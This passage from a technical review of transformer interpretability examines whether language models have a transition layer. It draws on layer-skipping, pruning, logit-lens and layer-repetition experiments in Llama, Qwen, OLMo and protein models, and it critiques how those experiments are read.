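Anyone who claims that two layers are redundant or equivalent therefore needs to name the test and the model. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B tolerates a new layer order but not copies of one layer, which resembles what Garcia found for single pairs in Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, most neighboring layers can also replace each other, so the same reasoning would suggest that they do similar work. But replacing one layer with its neighbor runs the neighbor only twice, while the center-copies test may run a layer ten times or more, so a model could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

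The choice of test can determine whether a model seems to have a boundary. Garcia found that replacement distance in GPT-2 XL spikes at layer 13, with a KL divergence of 0.83, between two groups of layers that can replace their neighbors. This looks like a transition layer, but Lad and colleagues' deletion and swap curves for GPT-2 models have no such peak in the middle. Layer 13 may do something its neighbors cannot, but that the rest of the model doesn't depend on very much.

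## Skipping a layer and tracing the effect on later layers and tokens

Most of the experiments so far evaluate an altered model by its output. This can show whether the model needs a layer's update, but not what the update is for. Later layers may build on the update, attention may carry it to other tokens, or it may only adjust the prediction at its own token. Csordás and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by skipping a layer and measuring how much each later layer's update changes.

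### The procedure

They first run a prompt through the intact model and record the hidden state h(l) that enters each layer l. Then they run the same prompt with layer s skipped and record the new hidden states h̄(l). For every layer l above s, the relative change in its update is

‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h̄(l+1) − h̄(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖.

Suppose layer l normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) when layer s is missing. The difference is (0, 3), which has length 3, so the relative change is 3/5 = 0.6. A value of 0 means layer l makes the same update with or without layer s. Repeating this for every pair of layers shows which layers depend on which.

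They measure the effect on the prediction as ‖y − ȳ‖, where y and ȳ are the original and altered probability distributions over the next token. If the probabilities of two tokens shift from 80 and 20 percent to 60 and 40, the norm is 0.28. They chose this norm over the KL divergence because it gave clearer plots.

A variant of the test skips layer s at a chosen position in the text and at all earlier positions, then measures the changes only at the tokens that follow. Those tokens still pass through every layer, so the skip can affect them only if attention brings them information from the earlier tokens that depends on layer s.

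Most of the results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues keep the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only in rare, long computations.

### What the second half of the layers affects

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates of later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. The contrast was starker in the variant that measured the effect on later tokens, where skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Yet when Csordás and colleagues skipped these layers at all tokens, the predictions changed about as much as when they skipped earlier ones. They conclude that layers in the first half gather information and build on each other's results, while layers in the second half work largely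 independently to refine the prediction for the current token.

This is the best evidence so far for a change of role near the middle of a language model, but it relies on maximum effects, and a low maximum is more informative than a high one. A low maximum means that even the most affected token in the sample changed little, although the sample covers only ten math problems and more examples could only raise the maximum. Skipping almost any layer will probably upset at least one prediction in those ten problems where two tokens were nearly tied, so layers can have similarly high maximums even if their typical effects differ. Lad and colleagues, who averaged over a million tokens, found that losing one middle layer usually does little harm.

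Some of the decline with depth in the variant for later tokens is also unavoidable, because an update can reach other tokens only through attention in the layers above, and a layer near the top has few layers above it. But a layer just past the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B still has almost 40 layers above it, so this cannot explain why its effect on later tokens is already so small.

### Other changes near the same depth

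Three measurements on the unaltered model change at about the same depth. The size of a layer's update relative to the residual stream is fairly steady in the first half, drops around the middle, especially for the attention sublayers, and rises again in the last few layers. The cosine similarity between the update and the stream is mostly negative in the later part of the first half, then turns positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as erasing features and positive ones as strengthening them. The logit lens prediction also begins to approach the model's final prediction, as measured by KL divergence and by overlap in the top five tokens.

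These three confirmations are not independent. Suppose a layer's update points exactly along the stream, so f = c·h for some positive c. The layer turns h into (1 + c)h, which is longer but has the same direction. Later layers normalize their input, so they receive nearly the same vector whether or not this layer runs. The logit lens also normalizes, so its prediction stays the same too. Small updates have a similar effect because they barely turn the stream. A run of small or parallel updates would therefore produce both the low influence on later layers and the stable logit-lens predictions. It would not explain why skipping a late layer still changes the prediction. For that, late updates must also have a part that points in a new direction that the model's final step is sensitive to.

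Residual growth, which makes late updates relatively small in Pre-LN models, may exaggerate the difference between the halves, but it cannot explain the drop at mid-depth by itself. If all updates had equal length and were at right angles to the stream, their relative size would fall smoothly, from 0.22 after 20 layers to 0.16 after 40 and 0.13 after 60. In the same simple model, removing any one earlier update would rotate the input of layer 70 by the same angle, whether the update came from layer 10 or layer 60. Skipping layer 10 would have a larger effect only because the layers in between can amplify the change.

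Growth is a more serious problem for studies that compare hidden states without altering the model. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense the similarities between all layers into one number,

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)),

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D equals L if all the hidden states are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. If each layer added an update of the same size that was uncorrelated with all the others, D would be 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth. A 64-layer model in which every layer contributed something new would thus seem to pass through fewer than two distinct states. In 15 of 16 language models, D was lower still, largely because the layers' updates are correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading such low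 values as a sign that models leave layers unused.

### How sharp is the change?

If there were a single transition layer, skipping it should disrupt the layers above far more than skipping either of its neighbors. Csordás and colleagues instead found a difference between two large groups of layers. They call the change in cosine similarity a sharp phase transition, but a change of sign is weak evidence of sharpness, because even a curve that rises slowly from negative to positive has to cross zero at some layer.

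Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated most of these measurements on Qwen2.5 models. They recorded the layer where the cosine similarity turns positive, the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens of the two predictions first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned models, counting layers from 0.

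| Model | Number of layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

In the largest model, the three points are spread over 14 layers. Csordás and colleagues looked at where the KL divergence starts to fall, not where it has fallen halfway, so this does not contradict them. But if the fall in the 32B model starts where the cosine turns positive, it takes another 12 layers to get halfway, which is too gradual for a transition at a single layer or even in a narrow band. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues say those based on the logit lens can be unstable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason at length, the KL threshold gave layer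 1 on GSM8K, but layers 20 and 24 on two other datasets.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If the change of role has a fixed depth, it should not move when a problem gets harder. A model that solved a problem in steps, one after another up the stack, would need more layers for more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on the rest of the computation at later tokens. The score rises when deeper layers matter more. They computed it for math problems at several levels of difficulty and for factual questions that take different numbers of steps to answer, with 20 examples at each level. It did not rise with difficulty in either case.

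They also erased single tokens by replacing a token's hidden state after a given layer with an average one, then measured the effect on the answer. If the model needs the results of earlier steps first in an arithmetic problem, tokens for later steps should stay important up to deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer and had little effect after that. The result was less clear for a two-step factual question. Haim and McNamee also tested where the answer stops depending on earlier tokens, using month sums, and put that point about two thirds of the way through the layers.

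Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent shift as questions got harder, from common sense to grade-school math to competition math, or after training on long chains of reasoning. Their results still varied with the text. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine turned positive at layer 16 on the easiest and hardest datasets, but at layer 11 on the middle one.

The depth score can also stay constant when the layers that matter change considerably. It is 20 if only layer 20 matters, but also if layers 10 and 30 matter equally. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspect that averages over many tokens, such as those of Hu and colleagues, hide real differences. They used short family stories with single-token answers. In one story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model has to complete the statement that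 Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Longer stories require the model to combine up to ten relations.

In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also copied hidden states between two versions of a story and found that models generally started passing information between tokens at earlier layers when the stories were longer. They describe the evidence from ordinary pretrained models as limited, and part of this pattern disappeared when they used more varied family relations. Still, the evidence casts doubt on the idea that the boundary stays at exactly the same layer for every text.

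### Differences between models and training methods

The results were similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and instruction tuning of the 70B model made little difference. In the Qwen 3 family, the two halves of the network differed less, and late updates stayed relatively larger, especially in the 14B model.

Qwen 3 32B has a different pattern. Its late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but its early layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier tokens. They seem to store information that the model starts to combine across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. Csordás and colleagues also found one layer in this model that draws on most of the earlier layers' results at previous tokens. It is the closest thing to a special layer in their study, but it appears to move information between tokens rather than turn a description of the input into a prediction.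 They did not report a separate test of whether the model can do without this layer.

The conference version of the paper by Csordás and colleagues adds the OLMo 2 family and reports the same overall findings. OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward part instead of the input, according to documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The change of role is therefore not limited to the standard Pre-LN design.

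Training can shift the balance between early and late layers. Kapl and colleagues found higher depth scores in models they grew by inserting copies of middle layers than in an ordinary model of the same size. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model had nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, as measured with the tuned lens, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Another method scales down the normalized inputs of deeper layers to make those layers more useful, but it lowered the depth score.

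What a model has to predict may also affect how many layers it uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and the models that had to predict only the answers used more of their layers for those answers than the models that also had to predict the questions. They suggest that predicting unpredictable text takes up capacity that a model could otherwise use for the answer. They based this comparison on reading the results for four examples by hand. When they fine-tuned an existing Llama model on arithmetic, the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

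### Layers at equal relative depth

If a 28-layer model has a transition at layer 14, a 48-layer model might have it at the same layer, at the same fraction of its depth, or somewhere unrelated. Csordás and colleagues compared two such models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's hidden state from the small model's. That required 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps and 80 days of computing on one graphics processor. They measured the error as

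‖h_large − M(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖,

where M is the map. The error was lowest for layers at about the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds best to a layer near 24 of the large one. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

If so, a step that takes one layer in the small model would take one or two in the large one, and relative depth would describe its location better than a layer number. But the experiment covers only one pair of models from the same family. Some correspondence is also bound to appear because both models start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions. Even if the two models computed different things in between, they could still match better at similar depths than at very different ones.

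*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of different depths on the same data and compared them with a theoretical network that carries out a known seven-step computation. The pattern of similarity between layers stretched to fit the available depth, although a model with too few layers made worse predictions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth. It proposes that many layers do similar work and their errors average out, so extra layers improve accuracy without dividing one smooth process into finer steps. In both accounts, the work is spread over many layers, which favors a diffuse change over a single transition layer.

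### The same test in protein models

Protein language models treat a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applies the skipping test to 26 of these models from seven families, with 40 proteins as input. Two of the families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, predict the next token, so the original procedure works for them. The others fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides, so no token is "later" in the sense the test requires. For these models, Siji and colleagues hid 15 percent of the tokens and skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, both hidden and visible. They then measured the effect at the hidden positions where the layer had still run, again keeping the maximum.

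In most model families, skipping a late layer had little effect on the rest of the computation. Skipping an earlier layer had a larger effect, and this difference often grew with model size. In ESM2, the difference was faint at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million upward. ProGen3 also showed the difference, but it did not grow in larger versions.

All five model families that fill in hidden tokens had two regions of low effect, one in the early layers and one in the late layers. The layers with the most influence on other positions therefore lie between them, so the role of the layers changes twice rather than once. The early region also shows that a layer can have little influence even when most of the model's layers come after it. Qwen 3 32B looks somewhat similar, since its early layers are largely independent.

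ESM3, which can take a protein's three-dimensional structure as input as well as its sequence, differs most from the usual pattern. Its weakest effects are mainly in the first half, and its late low-effect region is less sharply separated from the layers before it. Other measurements on the same model do change abruptly. When Siji and colleagues gave it only a protein's sequence or only its structure, the two sets of hidden states were very similar through the first 60 percent of the layers, then quickly diverged. Predictions of how mutations affect a protein, read from each layer, also improved mostly after that depth. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form and that later layers do most of the task-specific processing. That would be a real change of representation at a fairly fixed depth, but it would be specific to a model with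 two kinds of input, and the skipping test does not trace it to any single layer.

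## A reported decision transition and the layers around it

The most direct claim that language models have a transition layer comes from *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, which Boyu Shi, Chang Liu and colleagues published in 2026. They argue that a model's ability to choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question appears abruptly at one depth, and that pruned models collapse when they no longer reach this transition. (These are not the Shi and colleagues who traced massive activations to one layer.)

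### The Decision Margin

Their main measure is the Decision Margin. After layer l it is

DM(l) = average over questions of [ z(right option) − highest z among the wrong options ],

where z is the score that the logit lens gives an option at that layer. The paper's introduction describes the margin as a gap between probabilities, but the formula uses raw scores. Boyu Shi and colleagues call the layers with a negative margin the Silent Phase and those with a positive margin the Decisive Phase. The transition point is the layer where the margin crosses zero.

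The average margin can be negative even when the scores don't depend on the question, so a negative value doesn't mean that the model is biased toward wrong answers. Suppose option A always scores 1 after an early layer and the other three options score 0. If A is right on a quarter of the questions, the margin is +1 on that quarter and −1 on the rest, which gives an average of −0.5.

The early layers of Llama 3 8B look much like this. Boyu Shi and colleagues also counted how often each option scored highest (Option Frequency). A single option dominated until about layer 13. Between layers 13 and 18, the top choices spread out over the options, and then the margin turned positive. At least part of the change therefore happens in the five layers before the crossing, which looks more like a transition band than a single layer.

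Averaging over questions can also hide differences in where the transition happens. If the margin jumps from −1 to +1 at layer 12 on one question, layer 18 on a second and layer 24 on a third, the average crosses zero at layer 18, even though two of the three questions cross six layers away from it. The transition layer hypothesis requires the same layer for nearly all texts, which an average can't establish.

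### Pruning up to the crossing

Boyu Shi and colleagues report these crossing layers:

| Model | Number of layers | Margin turns positive at layer | Share of layers after the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 18 | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 19 | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 30 | 17% |

In the two Llama models, the crossing occurs a little past the midpoint, at roughly the relative depth where the layers of Llama 3.1 70B change their role.

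The researchers then pruned each model one layer at a time. At every step they computed the Block Influence of all remaining layers on 256 science questions, removed the layer with the lowest score, and measured the margin again. This procedure is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. When a removal caused a large drop in accuracy, they restarted from a set of layers of the same size, chosen all at once, to see whether the model could tolerate more removals in a different sequence.

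Pruning mostly removed Decisive Phase layers first. The margin shrank but still crossed zero, and the model kept choosing the right options. Once pruning reached the Silent Phase, the margin stayed negative through the last layer and performance collapsed. In Llama 3 8B, the first eleven layers removed were 18 to 28, counting from 0. The twelfth was layer 17, and the model had collapsed once it was gone. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, the researchers advise anyone who shrinks a model to protect the early layers that prepare its decisions.

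Across models and tasks, the crossing layer had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers a model could lose before collapsing. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the data come from only three models. With crossing layers of 18, 19 and 30, the correlation over the three models would be −0.997 if both Llama models failed at the same share and Qwen3 4B failed at any smaller one. The reported value mostly reflects that Qwen3 4B crosses later than the Llama models and collapses after losing a smaller share of its layers.

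### Twelve identical layers

A model with no special layer would produce the same pattern. Take 12 layers and a margin that starts at −0.55 and grows by 0.1 at every layer:

m(l) = −0.55 + 0.1 · l.

The margin is −0.05 after layer 5 and 0.05 after layer 6, so it crosses zero at layer 6. The final margin is 0.65. Deleting layer 6 alone lowers it to 0.55, as would deleting any other single layer.

This model also fails abruptly. Removing any six layers leaves a margin of 0.05, but removing a seventh brings it to −0.05, and the right option no longer wins. If the deepest layers are removed first, the seventh removal takes out layer 6, the crossing layer. The model fails just as pruning reaches the crossing layer, even though that layer contributes the same amount as each of the other eleven. Removing the shallowest layers first would also make the model fail at the seventh removal.

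Changing only the starting margin reproduces the link between a late crossing and fragility.

| Starting margin | Crossing layer | Final margin | Layers the model can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | 6 | 0.65 | 6 |
| −0.75 | 8 | 0.45 | 4 |
| −0.95 | 10 | 0.25 | 2 |

The last column is always 12 minus the crossing layer, so the correlation is exactly −1. A model that crosses late has few layers left to build a lead, so its final lead is small and a small loss can erase it.

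Qwen3 4B fits this additive model better than it fits the two phases. Pruning first removed layers 32, 31, 30 and 2, counting from 0. Layer 30 is the crossing layer, or the one just after it if the figure for the crossing counts from 1, and layer 2 is deep in the Silent Phase. Yet Boyu Shi and colleagues classify the model without these four layers as not collapsed. If losing any Silent Phase layer caused collapse once pruning had thinned the later layers, the fourth removal should have caused it. In the additive model, a network that crosses six layers before its end can lose any six layers.

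Like most earlier pruning experiments, this one changes the number of removed layers and their depth at the same time. Garcia's deletions in Llama 3.1 8B avoid this problem. Removing three layers a third of the way up the model did almost the same damage as removing three layers three quarters of the way up. But Garcia measured perplexity, not multiple-choice accuracy, so this doesn't settle the matter.

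### Fine-tuning and noise

Boyu Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B after removing 12, 13 or 14 of its 32 layers. Fine-tuning improved the margin in all three cases. It partly restored the crossing with 12 layers missing, but the margin still did not become positive with 13 or 14 missing. They conclude that training can strengthen what remains but can't make up for the missing depth.

The additive model gives a similar result. With seven of its 12 layers removed, the final margin is −0.05, and with eight removed it is −0.15. If fine-tuning raises each remaining layer's contribution from 0.1 to 0.125, the margins rise to 0.075 and −0.05, which is enough to rescue the first model but not the second. In Llama 3 8B, the thirteenth and fourteenth removals also took out layers 10 and 2, and losing a layer as early as layer 2 may cause separate problems.

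Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers removed fewer layers. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B averaged 84.6 percent on seven benchmarks with ten layers removed, slightly above the 83.8 percent it averaged with four removed. Because the models could adapt during fine-tuning, these scores don't show how much the original model used the missing layers.

The noise tests are harder to reproduce with a simple sum. They replaced a hidden state h with

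h + ε · σ(h) · n,

where n is random noise, σ(h) is the spread of the values at that layer and ε sets the strength. Scaling by σ(h) makes the noise comparable between layers even though the residual stream grows. In the Silent Phase, noise with a variance of 0.02 substantially reduced the margin. In the Decisive Phase, the margin stayed stable under stronger noise, such as a variance of 0.1 in Qwen3 4B.

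The researchers take this as evidence that the two phases differ in kind. But noise added at an early layer, like an early deletion, can cascade through more layers. If each layer enlarged a disturbance by 5 percent, noise added with 27 layers remaining would grow 3.7-fold, while noise added with four remaining would grow 1.2-fold. A boundary at layer 18 would require sensitivity to fall sharply there, and we can't tell a sharp fall from a steady decline by comparing whole phases.

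### Deleting layers 16 to 19

Boyu Shi and colleagues describe a margin that stays negative, jumps and then levels off. The identical layers of the additive model can't explain this shape, because they would make the margin rise in a straight line. The logit lens could exaggerate such a jump, as it did in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Deleting layers near where the margin crosses zero gives better evidence, because it changes what the model does.

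They deleted single layers and neighboring pairs around layer 18 of Llama 3 8B and measured percent accuracy on seven benchmarks. ARC has an easier and a harder set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. In WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Layers deleted | ARC, harder | ARC, easier | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande | BoolQ | Average |
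|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 80.3 | 57.2 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| 17 | 72.3 | 84.7 | 47.4 | 57.0 | 80.6 | 58.1 | 81.2 | 68.7 |
| 18 | 81.7 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 80.9 | 56.8 | 78.6 | 73.7 |
| 19 | 82.7 | 93.1 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 58.1 | 81.0 | 75.9 |
| 16 and 17 | 63.5 | 69.6 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 76.8 | 62.9 |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0 | 68.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 77.1 | 57.5 | 78.0 | 59.2 |
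| 18 and 19 | 65.7 | 80.4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 57.2 | 77.8 | 66.6 |

Deleting layer 17 of Llama 3 8B does more harm than deleting layer 19, by 7 points on average and by almost 25 points on HellaSwag. This contradicts the simplest additive model, in which every layer makes the same contribution and the two deletions would do equal damage.

An account with no boundary between two kinds of layer can still explain the asymmetry if layers contribute different amounts. For example, if layer 17 adds 0.3 to the margin and layer 19 adds 0.05, removing layer 17 does more damage. The asymmetry is good evidence that layers contribute unequally near the crossing. But a transition layer would also have to account for most of the change, and Llama 3 8B without layer 17 still answers 72 percent of the harder science questions and 85 percent of the easier ones, where guessing gives about 25 percent.

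The table has no row for the intact model, so it doesn't show the full damage from any deletion. It also covers only four neighboring layers. Layer 17 stands out among them, but layer 10 or layer 25 might stand out just as much among its own neighbors.

Deleting the crossing layer, layer 18, does not do the most damage either. It leaves an average of 73.7 percent, close to the result for layer 16. Boyu Shi and colleagues treat layers 17 and 18 together as a bottleneck. The two might even be the same layer if the crossing figures count from 1 and the deletion results count from 0, as the paper's lists of pruned layers do. The crossing would then match the damage more closely than the paper claims.

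The harm from deleting layer 17 also depends on the benchmark. It appears on both ARC sets, HellaSwag and MMLU, which mostly offer four options. On PIQA, WinoGrande and BoolQ, which offer two, deleting layer 17 did no more harm than deleting layer 19. The WinoGrande result is weak evidence, because the scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But PIQA and BoolQ scores are around 80 percent and could have fallen much further. A layer that performed a general change from input to output should matter for those tasks too.

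Deleting a pair of neighboring layers lowers accuracy more than the single deletions would suggest. On the harder science questions, the model scores about 82 percent without layer 18 or without layer 19, but 65.7 percent without both. The two single losses would add up to the joint loss only if the intact model scored 98.6 percent, which is implausibly high for this model. Each layer may partly compensate for the loss of the other. But accuracy also falls faster than the margin once many questions are close to a tie, so a threshold effect could produce the same result without any compensation.

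Deleting layers 17 and 18 together also shows that "silent" is too strong a name for a phase with a negative margin. The margin falls below zero, but the model still answers 55 percent of the harder science questions correctly, more than twice the rate of guessing. This is possible because the margin averages leads and deficits across questions. For example, a lead of 1 on 55 percent of questions and a deficit of 1.5 on the rest average to about −0.13.

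### What layer 17 might do

To choose an option, a model has to match the content of an answer to its label and carry that choice to the last token, which ordinary text rarely requires. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) located attention heads that seem to do this, which they call select-and-copy heads. A head computes a query at the last token and a key at every earlier one, and attends most where the two match. For each head, the researchers compared the query with the key at the line break after each option, ignoring the part of the calculation that depends on position, and took the best match as the head's choice.

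In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, the most stable select-and-copy heads are in layers 12 to 21. Four of them, one in layer 16, two in layer 17 and one in layer 18, were more accurate than the model's own answers on all four real benchmarks in the study. Disabling all the select-and-copy heads reduced accuracy to nearly random, but in some fine-tuned models, disabling the same number of random heads lowered accuracy about as much.

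These heads could explain why layer 17 matters for choosing among options without being a general transition layer. This explanation is incomplete, because the number of heads in a layer doesn't predict that layer 17 should matter more than layer 18. A longer list from Tulchinskii and colleagues contains 17 stable heads, with eight in layer 14 and three each in layers 17 and 18. One could test the idea by disabling only the select-and-copy heads of layer 17 and checking whether this causes most of the damage that deleting the whole layer causes.

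More direct evidence of a local step comes from another model. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote each question in versions that differed only in the position of the right answer, so the correct letter was A in one and B in another. While the model processed the version with answer A, they replaced the hidden state at the last token with the state from the same layer in the version with answer B. If the state at that layer already encodes the model's choice, the model's answer should change to B.

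In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the switch came at layer 24, with small effects at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag. A single attention head in that layer was responsible. This is about as sharp as transitions in language models get, and the evidence for it comes from changing the computation rather than reading a provisional answer. But it only shows where the chosen answer reaches the last token. The hidden states of earlier tokens may have contained the information needed for the choice many layers before that, as in Haim and McNamee's sums with months.

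### The crossing moves with the method and the task

The same experiment shows that the logit lens can detect an answer late. In Olmo, the right letter's logit-lens score rose most at layers 26 and 29, two to five layers after the copied hidden state could already change the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that finding nothing with the lens in earlier layers is uninformative. The Decision Margin uses this lens at every layer, so a crossing at layer 18 in Llama 3 8B might reflect a choice made a few layers earlier. A tuned lens could move the crossing, and Boyu Shi and colleagues' main result would be stronger if the crossing stayed at the same layer.

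Changing only the labels of the answer options can shift the decisive layer. When Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X on the same questions, Olmo's decisive layer moved by five places to layer 29. Its logit-lens predictions first favored the usual letters, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the new ones only at that layer. Copying hidden states also gave layer 29. The lens showed a similar switch at layer 23 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

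The Decision Margin also compares the options only with each other and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it doesn't show when the model has narrowed its answer to those options. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* puts the end of that narrowing at a transition layer, usually within the first half of the layers. The leading option can keep changing after that. In Pythia 6.9B, the top choice on MMLU switched repeatedly, and in a test of whether a text is positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead until the last layer on average. Because the Decision Margin detects when the right option takes the lead, the two measures would put the transition at different depths even on the same question.

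On ordinary text, the depth varies far more. Using the tuned lens, the paper found that when Llama 3 8B predicts a determiner such as "the", the word first reaches the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. Layer 18 is thus at best a typical depth for certain kinds of prediction, since many simple words reach the top rank much earlier.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), a larger study covering 28 models, also suggests that the format of the task sharpens the transition. It used the logit lens to measure the accuracy of the provisional answer after each layer, and compared this accuracy with the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the states differ between questions. The intrinsic dimension was usually between 5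 and 37, although the hidden states had 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

On multiple-choice questions, the intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward updates typically rose, peaked in the middle layers and fell, and accuracy often jumped soon after the peak. The dimension of the full residual stream changed more smoothly. When the model had to produce a number instead of choosing a letter, the transition was more gradual. In the larger models, accuracy on those problems began to rise just after the residual stream's dimension reached a low point, so a peak is not a general marker of a decision. Joshi and colleagues claim only a correlation between the change in dimension and the decision.

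Boyu Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study concentrates on multiple-choice tasks. They suggest that in open-ended writing, a transition might appear as the point where the text becomes coherent. Testing this would need a new measure, since such writing has no fixed set of wrong options to compare with the right one.

Their data also include a case with no crossing. On HellaSwag, the margin of Llama 2 7B stays negative at every layer, even before pruning. The researchers attribute this to the model's very low accuracy on that benchmark, which is reasonable, but it means the phases depend on the task as well as the model. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested the same model on HellaSwag with a different prompt, which added "none of the above" and "I don't know" to the four real options. The model's own answers were right 26.5 percent of the time, while the choices of a single attention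 head were right 33.0 percent of the time. The best heads for this task were in layers 14 to 18, so some information about the right answer was available in the middle layers, even though the Decision Margin places the model in the Silent Phase throughout.

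## Repeating blocks of layers

When researchers delete or reorder layers, each layer still runs at most once. Running a block of layers twice is a separate test. If a block adds F(x) to a hidden state x, two passes give

x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)).

Repeating a block does no harm only if the block can process its own output and the layers above it can use the result of two passes, although they were trained on the result of one.

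Only the first condition bears directly on a transition layer. If a block spans a change from an input format to an output format, its lower layers can't use what its upper layers produce. But the second condition can fail by itself. Suppose a block adds 5 to one coordinate on every pass and the next layers need a value near 5. After two passes the value is 10, and the model may fail even though the block could handle its own output. (Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer may fail for this reason too.)

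Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that plain repetition usually makes a model worse, and they blame the second condition. Their remedy is to take K smaller steps,

x(k+1) = x(k) + F(x(k)) / K,

so that in the example two steps of 2.5 end at 5. In a tiny network that they trained as an illustration, running a block twice raised the average error from 0.015 to 2.88, while two half steps raised it to only 0.36.

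They also used half steps to repeat blocks of different lengths in Qwen3 1.7B, which has 28 layers. The table shows the change in average score over 16 tasks. Layer numbers in this section start at 0.

| Layers repeated | Change in points |
|---|---|
| 14 | +0.18 |
| 12 to 15 | +0.55 |
| 11 to 16 | −0.82 |
| 8 to 19 | −0.63 |
| 0 to 27 | −27.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe a sharp drop in performance from six layers onward, but the 12-layer block lost less than the six-layer one, and both lost less than a point. If there were a transition layer anywhere between layers 8 and 19, repeating the 12-layer block should have caused a larger loss. The test is mild, though, because the block is applied in half steps, and the second half step starts from x + F(x)/2 rather than from the block's full output.

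### Seven layers of Qwen2-72B

The best-known gain from plain repetition comes from a blog post, *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026), which describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 on the 80-layer Qwen2-72B. Ng drew part of the inspiration from Goliath-120b, which a hobbyist had built by alternating overlapping 16-layer stretches of two fine-tuned Llama 2 70B models. The combined model still worked, even though hidden states went from about layer 16 of one model back to layer 8 of the other.

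Ng repeated every possible block of neighboring layers, 3,240 in all, and tested each altered model on two small sets of questions. In the first, the model had to calculate results such as the cube root of an 11-digit number without any written working, and near misses earned partial credit. In the second, taken from a test called EQ-Bench, it had to estimate how strongly a person in a described situation would feel certain emotions.

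The best block was layers 45 to 51. Ng repeated these seven layers in a fine-tuned version of the model, and the result took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. Ng reports the gains as percentages of the original scores, which makes some of them look large. The last column converts them to points.

| Benchmark | Score with repetition | Reported gain | Gain in points |
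|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MATH | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| BBH | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| GPQA | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
| IFEval | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

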